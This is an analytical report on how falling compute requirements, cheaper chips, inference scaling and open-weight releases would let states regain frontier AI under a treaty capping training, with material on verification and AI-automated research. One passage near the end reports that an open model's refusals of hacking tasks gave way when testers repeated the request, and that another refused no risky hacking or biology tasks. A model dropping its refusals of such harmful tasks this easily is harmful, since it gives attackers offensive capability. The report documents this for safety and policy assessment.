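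Many of the totals are small. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 running at full speed could do in eleven hours. The inventors used one machine with eight older chips. For nine of the 36 innovations, the FLOP were negligible. Several of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, so nobody had to train a model to show they work. Some still need a lot of hardware for a short time. Testing ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips, took almost no FLOP but required hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

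Barnett then found that capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. Real losses would probably be smaller, because researchers under a cap could economise or let their machines run longer. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

However, among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the FLOP required grew 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×) and the hardware required grew 2.1× a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and caps at that level may start to slow research. Such caps would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

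These figures leave out much of the compute used in research. Published papers seldom report failed experiments, and many describe only a first test. Proving that a method works at full scale can take far more compute. The list also omits post-training and anything that companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic kept secret. It is good evidence that small groups can have important ideas, but weaker evidence that they could turn those ideas into a frontier model without large experiments.

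### A forecast with slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reaches a much less encouraging conclusion for a state that hopes to keep improving its methods under a cap. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that the agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while the compute that developers used for research and training also grew exponentially.

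In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods, A. Efficiency improves through experiments:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

E is the compute available for experiments, and λ measures how strongly research speeds up as E increases. Dividing by A^β represents improvements getting harder to find as methods improve. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ ÷ β times that rate. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of A, and with it the growth of the time horizon.

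If experimental compute stopped growing, methods would keep improving, but ever more slowly. Suppose that methods had been improving 3.5× a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, and that experimental compute had been growing 4.1× a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for the training budgets of notable models. If doubling experimental compute also doubles the speed of research, so that λ is 1, the total gain in efficiency t years after growth stops is (1 + 1.41t)^0.89.

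| Years | Gain if experimental compute keeps growing | Gain if it stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5× | 2.2× |
| 3 | 43× | 4.3× |
| 5 | 525× | 6.4× |
| 10 | 276,000× | 11× |

The right-hand column is illustrative, since nobody knows λ well. It also describes a stricter measure than a cap on the size of training runs. Under such a cap, a company could still run any number of small experiments, perhaps even using chips that would otherwise have gone to a large run.

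The model treats compute as the only limit on research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI without needing more chips. They also compared larger and smaller models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizon rose with training compute along similar lines in both families, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The comparison supports the link between compute and capability, but doesn't test the assumption that compute alone limits research.

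They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. These dates are for frontier capabilities, which require more compute as well as better methods, so they provide little direct evidence of how fast an existing capability gets cheaper.

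### Where the studies conflict

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress, while Barnett concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't. Much of the difference arises because Barnett counts inventions, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much compute each one saves. Barnett's 36 innovations include both the Transformer and RMSNorm, a simplified way of keeping the numbers inside a model in a stable range. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching to RMSNorm from the most similar older method saved about 9%. A cap that prevented half the inventions could therefore prevent almost none of the progress or nearly all of it, depending on which inventions it prevented.

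It is disputed whether researchers would recognise a good method in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive at first. The Transformer's advantage was already large in 2017 training runs, so a cap at that scale would hardly have hidden it. A method that helps only above 10²⁴ FLOP, where Scher and colleagues would ban training, would be much easier to miss.

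Barnett also disagrees with Whitfill and colleagues about how researchers would respond to a shortage of compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, less growth in compute means proportionally less growth in efficiency. Barnett expects researchers to run smaller experiments, abandon failures sooner and look for methods that need less compute. The rise in compute per innovation is consistent with both views, because new ideas may need bigger experiments or researchers may simply use whatever chips they have.

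Nobody has measured catch-up progress under a cap, and all three studies mostly concern pre-training. In Forethought's comparison, holding compute constant roughly doubles the halving time. If a cap did the same to catch-up progress, the rate would fall from 10× a year to about 3×, which is a reasonable guess for an agreement that caps training but leaves research legal. The rate could stay nearer 10× for the first year or two, while developers use better data and existing large models.

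### AI that does AI research

This guess assumes that people still do most of the research. If AI takes over more of it, the rate could rise even while training runs stay the same size. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data from a leading developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed figures on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

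METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The speed-up is smaller, at 1.4 times, when models from all developers are included. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

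Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This suggests that some of Anthropic's methods would be valuable to a state trying to catch up. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk.

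Because gains multiply, doubling the speed of research squares the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year, so 3× becomes 9× and 10× becomes 100×. These figures show what is at stake and are not a forecast, because METR measured the progress of frontier models, and some of that progress comes from larger training runs. Anthropic was also free to use as much compute as it could buy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but this may not hold for a country under a cap.

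In the same survey for Epoch AI, Ho thinks training compute would probably hold automated researchers back. The usual test is whether doubling the total research effort to date more than doubles the efficiency of methods. If it does, AI researchers could set off a runaway, with each improvement producing enough extra research to make the next one come sooner. Faster measured progress makes this look more likely. But if much of that progress came from larger training runs, research effort achieved less than it seemed to, and a runaway is less likely. Ho leans towards the second conclusion, but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold within a year.

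A cap on training leaves a gap in a state's promise to forgo frontier AI, because it doesn't restrict inference, which includes research done with existing models. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence, which made inspection easier. METR's estimate makes that claim hard to defend for the models of late 2026. The parties to an agreement signed now would have to monitor what people use AI for, or accept that permitted models will help make forbidden ones cheaper.

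### Banning the research

The more direct remedy is to forbid the research itself. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary. If the compute requirement keeps falling threefold a year, home computers will eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think nobody should. They especially worry about sudden jumps, which would come with little warning, and cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at once. Gundlach and colleagues give a figure ten times larger for training runs of that period. An entirely different approach to AI might also need far fewer chips from the start.

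Their draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on spreading a training run over many small sites, and on better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. A technical body would classify this research as either controlled, meaning scientists may do it under supervision, or prohibited. States would also have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

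To back up the ban, the draft would restrict any training run above 10²² FLOP to a whitelist of approved techniques. Before a run began, the developer would have to submit all the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check the code and approve the run in writing. The list would presumably start with methods already public when the agreement took effect, and the technical body could add others later. Developers could then keep training medium-sized models with familiar methods, and an unfamiliar method in their code would be evidence of forbidden research.

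Smaller runs need no approval, and Barnett's figures suggest that many discoveries begin in them. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper together took 250 times less compute than the smallest run covered by the whitelist. A state could develop new methods below that level and save them for a breakout, but they might fail when scaled up. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small runs but not in large ones. The whitelist would thus do more to stop a state from testing new methods at scale than from coming up with them.

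Inspectors would therefore have to watch people as well as computers. Under the draft, each state sets up an agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes violations, and provides a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research and track where they work. They could also place permanent auditors in organisations such as former AI laboratories.

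Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Watching that many people is feasible, but about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project with many researchers and chips, but concede that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

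Most of these measures have precedents. Since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The courts have not settled whether this violates the right to free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped a case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could rule. States can also use incentives. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, so that they would have less reason to sell their knowledge. But AI research has many more civilian uses than bomb design, and far more people already know how to do it.

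The drawbacks would be considerable. Scientists would lose the freedom to publish and teach in a large part of computer science, and governments could abuse their new powers to track them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would concentrate power much more. Inspections might leak trade secrets. Everyone would also go without the benefits of better AI and more efficient chips, and the United States would give up its lead.

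### Whether a strict cap makes the ban unnecessary

Forethought argues that scale dependence weakens the case for accepting these drawbacks. Scher and colleagues justify their ban partly by the threefold yearly fall. If most of that fall came from methods that pay off only in ever larger runs, a firm limit on the size of runs would slow it without any control over research. The argument reverses if an agreement lets training runs keep growing, because good methods then become too obvious to miss. If nobody had invented the Transformer in 2017, even a clumsy version would stand out at today's scale, because it might beat an LSTM by 100×, compared with 1,000× for a good version.

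The argument is strongest for pre-training, where researchers have measured scale dependence. Forethought calls the position for post-training "deeply uncertain". Training a model to reason by rewarding correct answers seems to work poorly on small models, because the model must sometimes answer correctly for there to be anything to reward. That suggests scale dependence, but no study has measured how the gain changes with compute. Better data, by contrast, may help more in small runs. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps in small runs but stops helping in very large ones. If so, better filtering would be most useful to developers whom a cap confines to smaller runs.

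A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is also a million times the 10¹⁸ FLOP at which Forethought reports the slower rate. Researchers have had the compute to explore runs of that size for only a few years, and they may have missed large improvements. Forethought accepts that the past is a poor guide here, and that progress at constant compute could be faster or slower than the historical figures imply.

Even if the slower rate is right, a strict cap only delays the problem. If the compute needed for a renounced capability halves every 13 months, it would still fall about 23-fold in five years and 550-fold in ten. Scher and colleagues, however, want an agreement that can last for decades.

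## Cheaper chips, larger chip stocks and the cost of running a model

Better methods reduce the FLOP a training run needs, while hardware determines how many FLOP a state can afford and how quickly it can perform them. The computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5× a year since 2023. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown faster, by about 2.5× a year since 2024, because buyers have also spent more. A state with a fixed budget gains only from falling prices, unless its civilian industry keeps buying chips, in which case it also gains from a growing stock of them.

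### What a dollar buys

The 1.3× a year that Scher and Thiergart used matches an older estimate by Epoch AI, which divided the launch price of a complete Nvidia server by the eight chips inside and adjusted for inflation. This method doesn't account for how many of each chip people bought.

Epoch AI now divides the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. The data cover 24 types of chip from early 2023 to the end of 2025. Over that period performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold, with a fitted trend of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%). Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which is also a rise of 49% a year.

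Most of the improvement in performance per dollar comes from new generations of chips. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. An H100 bought at the end of 2025 gave about 25% more performance per dollar than one bought at the start of 2023, a gain of 8% a year. A state that cannot buy the newest chips therefore misses most of the improvement.

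The estimate uses the chips' theoretical top speeds and leaves out the cost of the rest of the server, the building and the electricity. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

### How fast the stock grows

In the same data, most of the growth comes from higher spending. In constant dollars, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on these chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, 16 times as much. Since each dollar also bought 2.5 times as much performance, the computing power sold per quarter grew about 40-fold. A state that had kept its budget constant could have bought only 2.5 times as much computing power per quarter.

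Growth in quarterly AI chip sales has slowed since the rush that followed the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. The world's total stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, whose *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that it had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026.

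| Growth in available computing power | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, older estimate (1.3× a year) | 1.3× | 2.2× | 3.7× |
| Fixed budget, newer estimate (1.49× a year) | 1.5× | 3.3× | 7.3× |
| Stock growing as fast as recent sales (2.5× a year) | 2.5× | 16× | 98× |

A 98-fold increase in the chip stock over five years is unlikely. Even with chips improving 1.49× a year, yearly spending on them would have to rise about 13-fold, to around $3 trillion. But growth at half that rate on a log scale would still increase the stock tenfold over the same period.

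The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets people keep using existing models, so demand for chips could keep growing after the signing. Every data centre built to meet that demand adds hardware that the state could divert. If the stock of chips grew 2.5× a year, those sold after the signing would make up 84% of it within two years. A cap on new chips would therefore have to start early to do much to limit the latent option.

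In an open breakout, a state could use every chip on its territory, but in a secret one it could use only chips that inspectors don't know about or don't watch closely. A larger industry makes it easier to hide a given number of chips, since 1% of 15 million H100-equivalents is 150,000.

### The shortage of 2026

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Companies wanted more chips to run AI agents, and memory had become scarce. Contract prices for two common types of memory were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned projects.

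Purchase prices rose too. In August Nvidia's customers learned of price increases above 15% on systems shipped from early 2027, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). In November *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that manufacturers were raising prices months after customers had signed contracts. Epoch AI's price series ends in 2025, so it doesn't include these increases.

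The rise in H100 rents up to March cancelled about ten months of progress at 49% a year for anyone renting the chips, but it would hardly deter a state. If H100s run at 40% of their top speed, a training run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-R1's, takes 2.8 million chip-hours. The higher rents would have increased the cost of that run from $4.7 million to $6.5 million. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the cost would have risen from about $590 million to $820 million.

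Availability was a bigger obstacle. By March customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, according to SemiAnalysis. A government renting chips on the open market might have waited months, whatever it was willing to pay. It would have avoided this delay if it could take over chips already running in its own country. The shortage also kept older hardware in use, with some customers renewing H100 contracts until 2028.

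Meanwhile, the stock of chips kept growing. Google's partner Broadcom doubled its shipments of computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Prices had risen because demand was growing faster than supply. The shortage therefore interrupted the fall in prices, which matters to a state on a fixed budget, but not the growth of the stock, which matters to a state with an expanding industry.

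The chip shortage may already be ending. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in late November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rents for Blackwell chips by more than a quarter. An agreement that banned frontier training could also create a surplus and lower rents, because it would remove a large source of demand while leaving the chips in place.

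### What chip controls can hold back

Control over a few stages of chip production gives governments some power over both trends. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory to the processor, limited output in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC's capacity for making advanced processors was also tight in 2026. A state cannot quickly replace these suppliers. Huawei, China's main chip designer, shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, while Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

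American export controls use this dependence to keep the best chips out of China. Their effect depends on which chips they cover. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the controls, and in Epoch AI's data it gives about a seventh as much performance per dollar as the GB300. With performance per dollar growing 49% a year, a buyer limited to the H20 is about five years behind. The gap is smaller for running models, because the H20 has fast memory and the comparison counts only arithmetic. Allowing exports of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, would remove most of the disadvantage. The think tank IFP estimates that in large clusters the advanced Hopper chips offer about 70% of Blackwell's price-performance for training, which leaves a gap of less than a year at the same growth rate.

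Smuggling weakens the controls further. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s at normal prices. The controls still make chips harder to get. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026*, citing Reuters, reports that Chinese black-market prices for these chips more than doubled between January and June 2026.

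Export controls do not slow the United States, and they may even increase its share of the world's AI computing power. Five American companies owned 71% of that power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Parekh expects that new limits on Chinese companies using Nvidia chips remotely in Southeast Asia will free capacity for American laboratories. If both countries renounced frontier AI, export controls would slow the growth of China's latent ability to build it, but only the agreement itself could slow the growth of America's.

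Scher and Thiergart see a different advantage in concentrating chips, since fewer governments then have to take part in inspections. They suggest that strong export controls and very good protection of model weights could for a while let the United States govern frontier AI through domestic law alone. That would limit other states' options without requiring the United States to give up its own.

### Running enough copies

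A state that breaks an agreement also needs hardware to run the model it has trained. One copy might be enough to help design a weapon, but automating a large part of a country's research would take thousands.

The chips used to train a model can usually run many copies of it. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, but writing a token takes only about 2, because the model's parameters stay fixed. Suppose a state trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 60 days. If the same chips worked as efficiently afterwards, they could write 45 trillion tokens in the next 60 days, enough for 174,000 copies each writing 50 tokens per second continuously. Chips are usually much less efficient at writing than at training, but even at a tenth of the efficiency they could run 17,000 copies.

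This surplus shrinks if the compute needed for training falls faster than the compute needed to run the model. Scher of MIRI compared two Alibaba models and found that the newer one took about an eleventh as much compute to train. It needed about a twenty-fourth as much compute for each token but wrote seven times as much text, so the compute for each test fell only about threefold. A state that reduced its cluster elevenfold to match the smaller training run could therefore have done less than a third as much work with the newer model as the full cluster could with the older one. For a state that needs many copies, running the model can become a larger obstacle than training it.

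### How fast running costs fall

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the price of reaching a given test score falls. They collected prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, covering April 2024 to October 2025, and always used the cheapest provider. To get the cost of a whole test, they multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used in Epoch AI's tests. By this measure, a reasoning model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them.

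The largest dataset, with 138 prices for 93 models, was for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers also used a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in software. For each test they fitted the equation

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years. The middle term adjusts for differences in score, so β₂ shows how the price of a fixed score changes, and the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. For their main results they excluded any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

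| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

The numbers are yearly price falls, with 90% intervals in brackets. The column for open-weight models is meant to remove the effect of competition. The owner of a closed model can charge far more than the model costs to run, then cut the price when a rival appears. Any company with chips can offer an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it.

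*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices plunged in 2026 while chip rents rose. Token prices fell partly because of cheap open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A state that runs a model on its own chips gains nothing when a company accepts a smaller profit.

To remove hardware gains, Gundlach and colleagues divided the total yearly improvement by 1.43, the factor for prices that fall 30% a year. But the older Epoch AI estimate they cite is that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, which is a factor of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 would leave about 3.6× a year. Dividing by Epoch AI's newer factor of 1.49 gives 3.1×, which still supports the paper's headline figure of about 3×.

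These estimates are still uncertain. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models instead of only those offering the best value, prices on the science test fell only 1.2× a year, less than hardware alone would explain. The rate also varied widely with the score, from 1.7× a year for the lowest range of science scores to 31× for the highest. Epoch AI gives an even wider range, from 9× to 900× a year depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues think earlier estimates were higher partly because they used prices per token and included the first months of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

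A reasonable central estimate is that better methods cut the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability by about 3× a year for a state that owns its chips, compared with a central estimate of 10× for catch-up progress in training. If the state can also keep buying newer chips, the cost of running the model falls about 4.6× a year.

Counting H100-equivalents misses some of this improvement. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in the year to November 2026, while its raw computing power grew 2.6×. Each H100-equivalent could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

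### Thinking longer instead of training more

Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it run longer on each answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this inference-time scaling. Reasoning models do this, which has greatly improved their results in mathematics, software engineering and science.

This lets a developer use less compute for training and more for each answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the best size for a model grows with the square root of its training compute. A training run 100 times smaller then produces a model a tenth of the size, and each token costs a tenth as much to write. The smaller model can write ten times as much for the same money. They also cite evidence that test scores rise with the logarithm of the compute used for answering, until they approach the maximum. A simple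 model of the trade is therefore

capability = a × ln(training compute) + b × ln(compute per answer)

A developer who divides training compute by r has to multiply the compute per answer by r^(a ÷ b) to keep the same capability. If a and b are equal, a training run ten times smaller means each answer takes ten times as much compute. The ratio of a to b varies between tasks, and the trade has limits, since extra compute per answer can't supply facts that the model never learned.

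The trade suits a state that needs a few very good answers. OpenAI reportedly spent about $3,000 per task running a model to get a record result on ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles. A government could easily pay that for one important problem, but it would be expensive for thousands of copies working all day. Developers have already spent much of the saving from cheaper models on getting better answers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the typical cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, even though the price of any given score fell, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

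A limit on training compute therefore doesn't fully limit capability, because a model trained below the limit may exceed the agreed level when given enough compute at inference. The limit also doesn't restrict the chips needed to run the model, which are part of the cost. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training but accept that future agreements may also have to cover post-training and inference.

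One proposal shows how hard it is to restrict training alone. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. By design, each group could still run models that think for a long time.

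A single group of 128 H100s may also become enough for training. At 40% of their top speed, the chips perform about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days. If the compute needed to match a given capability falls tenfold a year, that would be enough to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp one year after its release. Training a model to reason is also harder to detect, because much of the compute goes into generating trial answers, which looks like ordinary use.

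Limiting inference directly would require inspectors to know about every copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the weights so they can't leave a data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. This can work only for models whose weights nobody has yet released or stolen.

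## Released model weights and the skill a state needs

Better methods and cheaper chips make a given capability a little cheaper every month, but when a developer publishes a model's weights, the cost falls in a single day. Any state with enough hardware to run the weights can then have a model of that level without paying for its training, and nobody can recall the copies. To go beyond that level, the state still needs people or software that can train models.

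### What a download replaces

The training compute that a state needs for a capability C is

- zero, if an open-weight model has already reached C
- at most F₀ ÷ gᵗ, if none has

where F₀ is the requirement at the start and g is the yearly factor by which it falls. At 10× a year, better methods cut the requirement to slightly less than half in four months. A single release in the same period can cut it to nothing.

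The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the training run took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A state with 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about 170 days to repeat that run, even if it had the data ready and made no mistakes. A state that downloads the weights can skip the run. Some released models were trained on much larger clusters. According to the consultancy Trivium China (2026), the Chinese delivery company Meituan used more than 50,000 Chinese-made AI chips to train LongCat-2.0 and then released the weights for free.

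Running such a model takes far less hardware. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has about a trillion parameters and uses about 55 billion of them for each token. With a common form of compression that stores each parameter in half a byte, the model takes up roughly 550 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues doesn't monitor groups of chips that small, so a state could run one of the best open models without inspection.

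Weaker models need even less hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model for a single server scored ten points below the top score on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites the organization's August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

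A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, ban users, fix weaknesses or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. Users can also remove whatever restraint the developer trained into the model, though often they hardly need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, refused a few of the hacking tasks in AISI's tests but did them after the testers repeated the request. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

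A treaty could still ban the use of a released model, and inspectors could enforce the ban in large data centres. But copies of the weights would survive on private disks, and a state that later broke the agreement could start using the model the same day.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Every state can download open models, which match what closed models could do some months earlier. Published estimates of this lag range from about two to ten months, and much of the spread comes from differences in method.

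*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, it found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

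Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. Ergo was two days old, so its lag had grown only from 175 days to 177. Release-day lag measures how quickly developers can match an earlier model, but current lag matters more for a latent option because it measures how old the best downloadable capability is today. If a new open model appeared every three months, always 64 days behind at release, the average current lag would be about 110 days.

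Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model on its Capabilities Index and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test favours open models, because they count as having caught up if they score higher in at least 5% of recalculations with resampled benchmark scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

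Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fitted trends to METR's time horizons for software tasks and found that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The horizon for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open ones can. When the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one can handle tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla also found that the horizon for open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but that is doubtful because open developers learn so much from the closed models ahead of them.

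The lag is longer in hacking, one of the abilities that most worry governments. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI then tested whether models could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Both lags are shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

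| Source | Models and measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on release day, general ability | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka | Ergo on 3 December 2026, general ability | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open model, daily average for January–May 2026, general ability | 4 months (6 under the stricter test) |
| Mozilla | Trend in length of software tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
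| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The general figures probably understate how far open models lag. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, and that their developers may tune them more aggressively to public ones. A comparison across 17 benchmarks in 2026 put the lag at roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones, although badly hosted copies of the open models may have raised the second figure. Tests that few developers have prepared for also suggest a longer lag. When Epoch AI asked models to reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open models trailed by about seven months. Mozilla reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5 in a test of professional work. By the usual Elo formula, graders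 would prefer the closed model's work about 63% of the time. In a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%.

All these comparisons also leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so the true frontier is further ahead than the public one. AISI mentions that its testers did little to get the best out of the open models, so its results understate what a determined state would get from them by trying harder.

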